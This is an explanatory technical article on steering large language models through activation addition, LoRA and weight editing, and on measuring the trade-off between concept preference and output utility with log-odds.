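# Trade-offs between preference and utility when steering large language models

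## What does it mean to steer a language model, and what can go wrong?

Steering a large language model means changing its weights, or the intermediate values it computes while it runs, so that its text moves toward a chosen target concept, such as a tone, a topic or a character trait. A multiplier m usually sets the strength of the change, and a larger m means a bigger change. With a modest m, the text takes on the concept and otherwise reads much as before. If m is raised past some point, the model repeats itself, wanders off the task or produces meaningless strings of words.

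### From a string of words to a prediction

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the system draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it and predicts again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Prompts work through the same mechanism. An answer is a probable continuation of a question because the training text contains many questions followed by answers.

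The model computes these probabilities afresh for every token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers; in their 2025 draft, Jurafsky and Martin put the usual height of the stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. The model first turns the token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer). Each layer then reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. The equation for a single layer, in a slightly simplified version of the notation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), is

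$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. The plus signs matter for everything that follows. Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so a vector that somebody inserts halfway up stays in the sum that all later layers read, unless one of them happens to write something that cancels it.

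Much of the arithmetic inside a layer consists of affine steps, which multiply the incoming vector h by a weight matrix W and add a bias vector b, giving Wh + b. The term Wh depends on h, and therefore on the token and its context, while b is the same for every input. Training sets both W and b, and the steering methods discussed here all modify W, b or the output Wh + b.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the model still has to convert the logits into probabilities, and it does so with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

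$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against each other token by e, or about 2.7, whatever its starting logit. Changing an activation in a middle layer therefore affects the output by changing the logits, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

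### Why steer when one can ask?

The obvious way to get a cheerful review from a model is to ask for one. Prompting takes almost no effort and needs no access to the model's internals, so steering is worth using only if it offers something that prompting does not.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) changed a model's output by altering its activations instead of its prompt. They ran the model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". Without the addition, the model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With it, the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

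One attraction of steering is that m can be adjusted in small steps, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not. Prompting is also sensitive to phrasing and the order of examples, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations*. Turner and colleagues add a more speculative reason to steer. A model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain everything it needs to write eloquent mathematics, yet no prompt may bring that out, because the model has correctly learned that such text is improbable. Activating both sets of internal machinery at once might produce it.

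Steering can also add to the effect of a prompt. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested the combination on a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. One was corrigibility, which here means readiness to let developers change the model. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asked for the behaviour, and 0.93 with the same prompt plus a steering vector. But for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.67 with the system prompt alone and 0.63 with both.

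Activation steering requires a model whose activations the user can read and alter, which rules out most commercial interfaces. The user also has to choose the layer and the strength. Turner and colleagues doubt that steering could teach a model a new skill, which fine-tuning (further training of the weights) can do. Ostermann and colleagues suggest an approach that seems sensible: retraining the weights when a change should be global and lasting, prompting for quick exploration, and steering when the change should be temporary or conditional and the original model has to stay intact. They also warn that steering toward one attribute can disturb others because a model's internal representations overlap.

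Ostermann and colleagues reserve "steering" for interventions on activations, while Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, also include weight changes that are scaled by a multiplier. The broader definition suits a study of trade-offs, because a scaled weight change can be too strong, just as a vector added to the activations can.

### One prompt, four outputs

Suppose someone steers a model toward praise and then asks it for a short restaurant review. Xu and colleagues use a prompt like this to separate two things that steering affects, preference and utility. Preference is the model's tendency toward the target concept rather than its opposite, regardless of the quality of the text. It does not refer to what a user prefers. Utility is the model's ability to do the task with coherent, relevant output, regardless of the concept. The sample outputs below are theirs.

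| Output | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| "The food was excellent and the service was wonderful" | toward praise | high |
| "The food was terrible and the service was disappointing" | toward criticism | high |
| "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" | apparently toward praise | low |
| "Here is a Python script to scrape restaurant data..." | no sign either way | low |

The damning review is a perfectly good review, but the steering failed. In the word salad, the push toward praise evidently worked, but the text is unusable. The script contains neither praise nor criticism, but this doesn't mean the model has no preference between the two. Preference is a property of the model's probabilities, and a finished text is only evidence about it. A model that drifts into writing a script might still be overwhelmingly likely to write a glowing review if it wrote a review at all.

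Most evaluations of steering nevertheless score finished text, often with a judge model, a second language model that grades the first one's outputs. These scores can be misleading. Suppose we steer a model toward writing favourable reviews and sample 100 outputs at each of two strengths. At the moderate strength, all 100 are readable and 90 are favourable. At the higher strength, only 50 are readable, but 99% of those are favourable. A judge that counts favourable reviews finds 90 in the first case and about 50 in the second. Anyone who sees only those totals will conclude that stronger steering made the model less inclined to praise, when it made the model more inclined to praise but much less able to write a readable review.

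A cruder scorer, such as one that counts positive words, errs in the opposite direction and would give the word salad a high score. Turner and colleagues used a measure of this type when they steered GPT-2-XL, a small OpenAI model from 2019, toward the topic of weddings. When they steered at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. This is strong evidence that steering introduced the topic, but it doesn't show whether the sentences around the word made sense.

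In another experiment they did measure the two separately. The task was to continue favourable film reviews in an unfavourable tone, using OPT, an open model from Meta. Their method raised the share of unfavourable continuations from 0.175 to 0.432, but it also raised disfluency, a score for how improbable another language model finds the text, from 8.95 to 24.2. A rival method called PREADD-S, which works on the output probabilities instead of the activations, reached 0.631, with a disfluency of 68.4. PREADD-S is clearly better on tone alone, but whether it is better overall depends on how much fluency one is willing to give up for tone.

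Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using two fixed reference answers to the same prompt, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. They measure the probability the model assigns to each answer instead of grading the text it generates, then express both preference and utility as log-odds.

### Log-odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If a model would praise the restaurant with probability 0.8 and criticise it with probability 0.2, the odds of praise are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Equal probabilities give log-odds of 0, and swapping the two probabilities in the example gives about −1.39.

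Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so they are a poor way to measure changes in a model that already strongly favors one option. A move from 0.99 to 0.999 looks small, but it multiplies the odds by about ten, which is an increase of 2.3 in log-odds. Log-odds also relate directly to the model's logits. When softmax is applied to only two options, the log-odds of one option equal its logit minus the other's. An intervention that adds a fixed amount to that difference therefore changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the starting point.

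### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than today's language models. Researchers working on image generators found that moving a point in the generator's internal space along one direction could make the face in the picture smile. For text, Ostermann and colleagues point to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value researchers could set to make a model's writing positive or negative. By 2022 another group was finding steering vectors for frozen language models, but they had to search for each new vector by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train models.

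Turner and colleagues eliminated the search in August 2023. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. But a single pair also captures many unintended differences, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment.

In December of the same year Panickssery and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so that most of what had nothing to do with the behaviour cancelled out. They also ran into the limit. Larger multipliers made the model's open-ended answers worse, in the judgement of both human readers and GPT-4, and they restricted the range of multipliers for that reason. (The conference version of August 2024 gives the first author's surname as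 Rimsky, so Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) is the same paper.)

People who steered models thus knew about the damage from early on, and mostly handled it by keeping m small. At the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Xu and colleagues named the pattern and compared it across methods. Earlier work had largely studied activation steering, the fine-tuning of selected weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a frozen weight matrix) in isolation, with different objectives and tests. Xu and colleagues applied a multiplier to all three and ran them on two mid-sized open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In each case, stronger steering increased preference and reduced utility. They attribute the lost utility to activations leaving the region that the rest of the model can turn into sound text. Their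 experiments mostly concern traits and styles, and they say that multi-turn reasoning and safety-critical content remain largely unexplored.

The trade-off looks similar in three very different methods, so it needs a common explanation, which must answer three questions. How does adding a vector or changing a weight matrix shift the model toward a concept? How much does a shift of a given size reduce coherent, on-task output? At what strength does the output break down, and why at that strength?

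## How do activation addition, LoRA and weight editing move a model toward a concept?

Activation addition directly changes the activations a model computes, while LoRA and weight editing change its weights. All three in effect add a vector to the activations. They differ in where that vector comes from, how much work it takes to produce, and whether it is the same for every input.

### Activation addition: subtract, average, add

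The basic recipe needs no training. Panickssery and colleagues run the model on their pairs of multiple-choice prompts and record the residual stream at the answer letter in some layer L. (One corrigibility question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents.) The steering vector is the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

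Here p is the question, c₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the other letter, a_L is the activation at layer L, and |D| is the number of pairs.

An obvious weakness of the recipe is that the activations also record whether the letter was an A or a B. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter. A dataset is useful only if the activations also separate by behaviour, which they began to do about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10.

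To choose the layer, they added and subtracted the vector at each layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. They then added mv to the residual stream at the chosen layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

Making a vector this way took them less than five minutes on one graphics processor, because the model only has to run forwards. Fine-tuning the smaller model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two processors. Xu and colleagues find v by gradient descent in some of their runs. This takes more computation to prepare, but applying v still takes little, since it is a single vector. The original model can be restored by no longer adding v.

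### LoRA: train two thin matrices

LoRA begins with a set of texts that show the concept and a weight matrix W that turns k numbers into d numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust every entry of W. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), starts from the hypothesis that the adjustment a task needs has low rank, which means that it acts along only a few directions. If so, a product of two thin matrices is enough:

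$$\Delta W = BA$$

A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r is a small number such as 8.

Training freezes W and fills A with small random numbers and B with zeros. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the reason for the zeros: BA is then zero as well, so the adapter contributes nothing at the start and the model begins as an exact copy of the original. Gradient descent then adjusts A and B until the model assigns high probability to the training texts. (There is usually also a constant factor, written α/r, which scales the product, as *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025) explains. It belongs to the trained update and is separate from the steering strength m, which multiplies the whole thing afterwards.)

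In LoRA, multiplying an activation h by the matrix A gives r numbers, each of which measures how far h extends along one row of A. The matrix B then converts each number into a shift along one of its columns. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as conditional steering, in which the rows of A set the strengths and the columns of B supply the directions. When r = 1, A has one row and B has one column. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes this rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

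After training, one can keep B and A separate, which adds two small multiplications per token, or add BA to W once, which adds no computation while the model runs. Keeping them separate makes it easy to change m from one request to the next, whereas changing m after merging means rewriting W.

### Weight editing: train or compute a change to one matrix

Weight editing also changes only a small part of the model, but it doesn't restrict the update to thin factors as LoRA does. It usually targets the feed-forward part of a layer, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP widens the incoming vector with an up-projection, applies a non-linear function, and uses a down-projection to return the result to the width of the residual stream. Xu and colleagues edit the down-projection of one layer (layer 20 in Gemma, layer 14 in Qwen) by local fine-tuning, which trains this matrix in the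 ordinary way and freezes everything else. They put their LoRA adapters on the same matrix, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

It is also possible to compute the change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats the MLP as a memory, in which the input to the down-projection is a key and its output is the value stored under that key. Its method, called ROME, replaces one value. Suppose someone wants the model to answer "England" where it now answers "France". ROME takes the input to the down-projection at the last token of the subject as the key k\*. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that would make the model answer "England" if the matrix produced it. So far no weight has changed. The last step, in the plain account that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives, is to add a rank-one matrix Δ for which (W + Δ)k\* ≈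 v\*. The simplest matrix of this kind is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

The matrix added to W gives exactly the missing difference v\* − Wk\* when multiplied by k\*, and zero when multiplied by any input at right angles to k\*. ROME's own formula also accounts for the other keys in use, to disturb them less. Its successor, MEMIT, writes many associations at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes MEMIT as solving a least-squares problem in which some terms preserve the old associations and others install the new ones, with the change spread over several layers.

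ROME and MEMIT were built to edit facts, using the last token of a fact's subject as the key. A trait such as a cheerful tone has no subject that could provide this key, so work on traits mostly relies on local fine-tuning, although a recent method called Steer2Edit computes weight changes from a steering vector.

Undoing a weight edit is easy with a copy of the original matrix or the change, but is a research problem without either. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies which layer was edited, using a method that depends on the recognisable pattern ROME's rank-one updates leave in the weights.

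To compare sizes, suppose the down-projection takes 16,384 numbers and returns 4,096.

| Change | Numbers to store | How to undo it | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 4,096 | stop adding it | one vector addition |
| ROME edit (rank one) | 20,480 | subtract the edit | none |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 163,840 | detach or subtract BA | two thin products, or none if merged |
| Full change to W and b | 67,112,960 | restore the saved original | none |

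The full change is more than 16,000 times the size of the vector. It is less clear whether the extra size helps with steering, because a concept such as praise may need only one direction.

### The common formula

All of these changes act on an affine step, Wh + b. Xu and colleagues write the altered step as

$$h' = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Subtracting the original output leaves the change that the intervention makes to the activation:

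$$\Delta h = m_1\,\Delta W\,h + m_2\,\Delta b$$

For activation addition, m₁ is zero and Δb is the steering vector. For LoRA, m₂ is zero and ΔW is BA. Local fine-tuning uses both terms and multiplies each by the same m.

The term ΔW h depends on the input, while Δb is the same for every input. Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers and the second measures praise. The steering vector (0, 1) with m = 1 raises the praise coordinate by 1, whether the input is (2, 1) or (1, −2).

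A LoRA adapter with the column B = (0, 1) and the row A = (0.5, 0.25) makes a change that depends on h. For h = (2, 1), the row gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, so Δh = (0, 1.25), a slightly larger push than the vector's. For h = (1, −2), it gives 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, so the adapter has no effect at any value of m. For h = (−2, −1), it gives −1.25, so the adapter pushes the model toward criticism.

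Because B has only one column, every push here lies along the praise axis. An unrestricted ΔW can push different inputs in quite different directions. For example, a ΔW with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere adds (1, 0.5) to the first input and (0.5, −1) to the second.

### How much do trained adapters depend on the input?

The vector a LoRA adapter adds can vary with the input, but training may make little use of this. To study what adapters add, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on data that hinted at a concept without naming it. In one example, the data was a long series of choices that always took the risky option, and the model could then describe itself as a risk-taker. In one set of experiments, they placed the adapter on the down-projection of a single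 layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

Almost all the vectors lay along one line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Wang and colleagues summarise the result by calling the adapter a constant steering vector. That description is slightly stronger than the measurement supports, because cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value ignores sign. The adapter in the example above, whose pushes were 1.25, 0 and −1.25 along the same axis, would also have cosine similarities of 1 in absolute value wherever its output was not zero.

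Wang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they extracted the direction, fixed its length and used it in place of the adapter. On a task in which the model had to work out a hidden arithmetic function, the extracted vectors could match the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and generalised less well. So the constant part accounts for much, but not all, of the adapter's effect. These cases also favour a constant vector, because each adapter had essentially one thing to learn.

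Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give evidence on the other side. They train a probe, a small classifier that scores an activation for a concept, and steer in the direction that raises the score fastest. Their probe is a quadratic function, so this direction depends on the activation. To test whether that helps, they also steered with the direction frozen at its average. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, Llama-2-7B scored 20.4 with the adaptive direction and 13.5 with the frozen one, on a measure that multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. An ordinary difference of means, which is also a constant vector, scored 18.8, so most of the loss came from freezing this particular probe rather than from using a constant vector. On their main multiple-choice measure, the scores were 35.4 and 33.7, a gap about as large as the variation between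 runs.

The effect of a constant Δh can also depend on the input. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Although they added the same vector to the last token every time, the model got nearly all new examples of the trained kind right. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to in later layers, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. The formula describes only the change at one layer, not what later layers do with it.

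### Where the unity is exact and where it is only formal

For one affine layer, the formula is exact at any strength because deriving it only requires multiplying out brackets. Adding the same vector to the layer's output at every token is equivalent to changing the layer's bias. Zhu and Khalili show that their adaptive steering, which adds a linear function of the layer's output, can likewise be merged into the layer's weights beforehand, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

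A model's architecture limits how activation steering can be built into its weights. The residual connection, which carries the old activation past each layer, has no weight matrix. Zhu and Khalili point out that input-dependent steering of the residual stream therefore has no obvious place in the weights and generally has to run as an extra step. A constant vector is easier, since it can be added to the bias of the last matrix that writes to the stream. In Gemma 3, however, there is a normalisation step between the MLP's output and the stream, so adding a vector before that step has a different effect from adding it afterwards. An altered bias also acts on the prompt, whereas Panickssery and colleagues add their vector only after the prompt.

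Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far the correspondence extends across a whole MLP of the type most current models use. They compare a small change to the MLP's input with small changes to its three weight matrices. To first order, ignoring products of small changes, the two effects have the same form except for one term from the change to the down-projection. Steering before the MLP cannot reproduce that term, but steering after it can. Steering after the MLP still misses changes in attention and in the path around the MLP. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output accounted for only 40 to 70 percent of the size of the layer's total output.

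They therefore recommend steering at the very end of the layer. On average, this came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 percent as many parameters. They train a function of the activation there, not a fixed vector, so the result is better evidence of where to intervene than of how well a constant shift can replace training. Steering and retraining weights also remain different in principle, because retraining the MLP's output matrix leaves the path around the MLP alone, while steering after the MLP's output has merged with that path has to change both together.

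Adapters in several layers cause a further problem, since each one changes the input to the next. Ignore the biases and non-linear functions, and put an update in each of two successive layers:

$$(W_2 + m\Delta W_2)(W_1 + m\Delta W_1)h = W_2W_1h + m(\Delta W_2W_1 + W_2\Delta W_1)h + m^2\Delta W_2\Delta W_1h$$

The last term grows with the square of m. Suppose every quantity is a single number, h and both weights are 1, and both updates are 0.1. At m = 1 the output is 1.21, and leaving out the last term gives 1.20, which is close enough for most purposes. At m = 10 the output is 4, but the formula without that term gives 3. Dozens of layers add terms in higher powers of m, and no single Δh describes the intervention at all strengths.

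This matters most when someone scales an update beyond m = 1. Training adjusts B and A, or ΔW, to give good text at m = 1 and never tests the update at any other strength. Multiplying the update by 3 moves the weights further along the same line, as the related practice of weight arithmetic does, but nothing in training ensures that the resulting model writes sensibly. A difference of means isn't fitted to any strength, and m = 1 is just the average gap between two sets of activations. The same value of m therefore means different things for different methods, so we learn very little by comparing them at equal m.

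### First-order steering: from adapters to vectors

If an adapter acts almost like a constant vector, we should be able to compute that vector from the adapter. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) does this because vectors derived from adapters might combine better than those derived from contrasting examples. Steering vectors for different behaviours often interfere when added together, while LoRA adapters combine fairly well.

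Write h′(x, m) for the activation at the chosen layer when the model processes input x with the adapter at strength m. As m rises from zero, the activation traces a curve. First-order steering replaces the curve with its tangent at m = 0, which is a first-order Taylor approximation:

$$h'(x, m) = h(x) + m\,g(x) + r, \qquad g(x) = \left.\frac{\partial h'}{\partial m}\right|_{m=0}$$

The vector g(x) is the direction in which the adapter starts to move the activation, and r is the approximation error. Since g(x) depends on the input, Kunda and colleagues average it over a sample of prompts to get the steering vector. For several behaviours, they compute one vector per adapter and add the vectors.

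The method makes two separate errors, and Kunda and colleagues bound both. Replacing the curve with its tangent costs at most

$$\|r\| \le \frac{m^2}{2}\sum_i \max\left|\frac{\partial^2 h'_i}{\partial m^2}\right|$$

where the sum runs over the entries of the activation and the maximum over strengths between zero and m. The second derivative measures how sharply the curve bends, so the bound is small for a nearly straight path and grows with the square of the strength. With several behaviours at once, a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, takes its place. Averaging over prompts is the other source of error. Its mean square is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the greatest distance between two activations in the sample and Q is the fastest rate at which g changes as the input changes.

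In the LoRA example above, there is one affine layer, so the path is a straight line and the first error is zero at any strength. But g(x) is (0, 1.25) for the input (2, 1) and (0, 0) for (1, −2), so the average, (0, 0.625), is wrong for both, with a mean squared error of 0.39. L² is 10 and Q² is 0.3125, which gives a loose but valid bound of 1.56. Conversion thus works well when the adapter's effect is nearly proportional to its strength and nearly the same for every prompt. However, both bounds apply to the activation and don't measure how much a given error there will change the text.

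Kunda and colleagues used three small open models and trained adapters for three styles: answering through laboured analogies, answering in bullet points, and using pompous, archaic language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training examples for each style. Separate classifiers, nearly perfect on held-out examples, detected whether a steered model's answers showed the style. The tests covered the styles alone and in combination, and each score is the percentage of answers in which a requested style appeared.

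They also developed HeRD-Merging, a way of merging adapters. It adds small correction matrices that act only when two or more behaviours are active, and sets their weights partly to reduce the curvature and the variation between prompts. The results below use HeRD-Merging. Simply adding the adapters gave steering vectors that were a little worse on average (42.6 percent against 46.4 percent at a single layer).

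| Model | First-order vectors, one layer | Best other steering method, one layer | First-order vectors, all layers | Merged adapters, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7 | 25.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0 | 31.3 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

At a single layer, first-order steering had the highest average on all three models. Its mean across them was 46.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the next-best method and 27.4 percent for difference of means in the style of Panickssery and colleagues. Most of that advantage comes from Qwen. On Gemma the lead was 0.7 points, which is too small to mean much.

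The last two columns test the conversion more directly, since the vectors there come from adapters trained at all layers. The vectors keep most of what the adapters can do on Qwen, but only about half on the other two models, where some behaviours disappear. On Mistral, the merged adapters produced the requested analogies in 76.0 percent of cases and the vectors in 0.3 percent. Part of the reason may be that an analogy has to suit the question, so the shift it needs varies from prompt to prompt, whereas a bullet point is much the same everywhere. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the vectors produced analogies in 66.0 percent of cases on Qwen. Using every layer also made Mistral perform worse than using one, which is consistent with errors building up from layer to layer.

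First-order steering also loses the main saving of activation addition, because someone has to train the adapters first. The scores measure only style, not whether the answers are coherent. ODESteer, a rival method that moves each activation in ten small steps, reached 70.8 percent for bullet points on Mistral, more than first-order steering did at one layer, but its sample answer to a user with a failing graphics card began "This I—II 1 111".

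## How can preference and utility be measured on the same scale?

Xu and colleagues calculate both preference and utility from the model's losses on the two reference answers to a prompt. A classifier that only checks for bullet points cannot measure utility, because it gives the same score to a helpful list and a nonsensical one.

To find the loss on an answer, they run the model on the prompt q followed by the answer and read off the probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ that it gives to the answer's T tokens, each given everything before it. Multiplying these gives $P(A \mid q)$, the probability of the whole answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

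$$L(A) = -\log(\pi_1 \pi_2 \cdots \pi_T) = -(\log \pi_1 + \log \pi_2 + \dots + \log \pi_T)$$

A loss of 0 means the model was certain to write exactly this text. Each extra unit of loss divides that probability by e.

### Deriving the two log-odds

Call the concept answer $A_p$ and its opposite $A_n$, with losses $L_p$ and $L_n$. Xu and colleagues assume that two independent things determine whether the model writes one of them. It has to do the task properly, which happens with probability u, and it has to come down on one side, which is the concept's side with probability p and the opposite side with probability 1 − p. This gives

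$$P(A_p \mid q) = u\,p, \qquad P(A_n \mid q) = u\,(1-p)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels u, and adding them cancels p. Since each probability equals e raised to minus the loss, the results are

$$\text{preference log-odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = L_n - L_p$$

$$\text{utility log-odds} = \log\frac{u}{1-u} = \log\frac{e^{-L_p}+e^{-L_n}}{1-e^{-L_p}-e^{-L_n}}$$

Preference is 0 when the two answers are equally likely. Utility is 0 when the model is as likely to write one of those two answers as it is to write something else.

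A simpler version of the first formula works for one-token answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) follows earlier work in subtracting one answer token's logit from the other's. This gives the preference log-odds exactly, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, which cancels. Utility depends on that total, so the two logits alone don't determine it. For example, logits of 5 and 3 always give a preference of 2, but the two tokens' combined probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

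There is also a theoretical reason to use log-odds for steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction d in activation space and that a logistic classifier can read the concept off an activation. Adding md to the activation, where m is the steering strength, then adds m times the squared length of d to the concept's log-odds. Equal steps in m should therefore produce equal steps in log-odds, at least until m becomes too large.

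### Three strengths worked through

Suppose someone steers a model toward praise and measures its loss on a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review at three steering strengths. The losses are per-token averages, which Xu and colleagues allow when the two answers differ in length.

| Setting | $L_p$ | $L_n$ | $e^{-L_p}+e^{-L_n}$ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
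| Unsteered | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.503 | −0.4 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.433 | 1.2 | −0.27 |
| Strong | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.068 | 1.0 | −2.62 |

The unsteered model leans slightly toward criticism. Moderate steering lowers the loss on the favourable review and raises the loss on the unfavourable one, so preference rises by 1.6 while utility falls by only 0.28. At the strong setting, both losses are high but the gap between them has hardly changed, so preference falls only from 1.2 to 1.0 while utility drops by another 2.35. Judged by preference alone, the moderate and strong settings would look nearly equivalent.

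In log-odds, the first step raises preference by 1.6 units and lowers utility by 0.28. The second step lowers utility far more without raising preference. The shared scale is useful for tracking these changes, but a unit of preference need not be worth a unit of utility.

### Independence is an interpretation

The derivation doesn't show that preference and utility are independent, because it would work for any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1. Both equations hold if u is the sum of the two probabilities and p is the first one's share of that sum. For example, if the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3 and the chance of snow is 0.1, then u is 0.4 and p is 0.75. Because rain and snow make up nearly all precipitation, u is roughly the chance of precipitation, and p is roughly the chance that any precipitation is rain. If the 0.1 were instead the chance of a train strike, u and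 p would have the same values, but u would no longer describe anything in particular.

The factorisation therefore holds for any set of losses. The substantive claim is that the sum measures the model's competence and the share measures its leaning. Xu and colleagues justify this claim by citing earlier work that treats concept directions as orthogonal, an assumption Bigelow and colleagues also make. But orthogonality is a property of directions in activation space, and it doesn't imply that moving activations along one direction will leave the total probability of two particular texts unchanged.

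Interpreting utility as the probability of a valid answer is most convincing when the two answers measured are the only valid ones. Bigelow and colleagues ask a model whether a given statement is something it would say, and allow only "Yes" or "No" as answers. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3, its utility is 0.9, which is the chance that it answers in the requested form. The interpretation is least convincing for a task like writing a restaurant review, because very many reviews would be good and the measure uses only two.

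### Two texts are a small sample of what a model can do

Other valid wordings take probability away from the reference answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions, where a model may split its probability between "computer" and "PC" although only one is an answer option.

To see the effect on the two log-odds, let $r_p$ be the chance that a model writing a good favourable review writes exactly the reference text, and let $r_n$ be the same for unfavourable reviews. The probabilities of the two texts are then $u\,p\,r_p$ and $u(1-p)r_n$. Xu and colleagues' formulas implicitly set both $r_p$ and $r_n$ to 1. This makes the preference log-odds off by $\log(r_p/r_n)$, but differences in preference between steering strengths are still correct if steering doesn't change that ratio.

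The utility measurement is worse, because the sum is now $u\,[p\,r_p + (1-p)\,r_n]$, which depends on p. Suppose u stays at 0.9, $r_p$ is 0.001 and $r_n$ is 0.0001, so that the favourable reference is the more predictable text. If steering raises p from 0.4 to 0.8, the measured utility log-odds rise by 0.58, although the model's ability to write a review has not changed.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) studied the same sum, which they called the probability mass on answer choices, in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, before anyone used it for steering. They tested six models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Listing the choices in the prompt raised the sum substantially, but it also substantially reduced accuracy for some models, including OPT 30B and a GPT-3 model called curie. A model can thus become less accurate even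 as it becomes more likely to give one of the expected answers.

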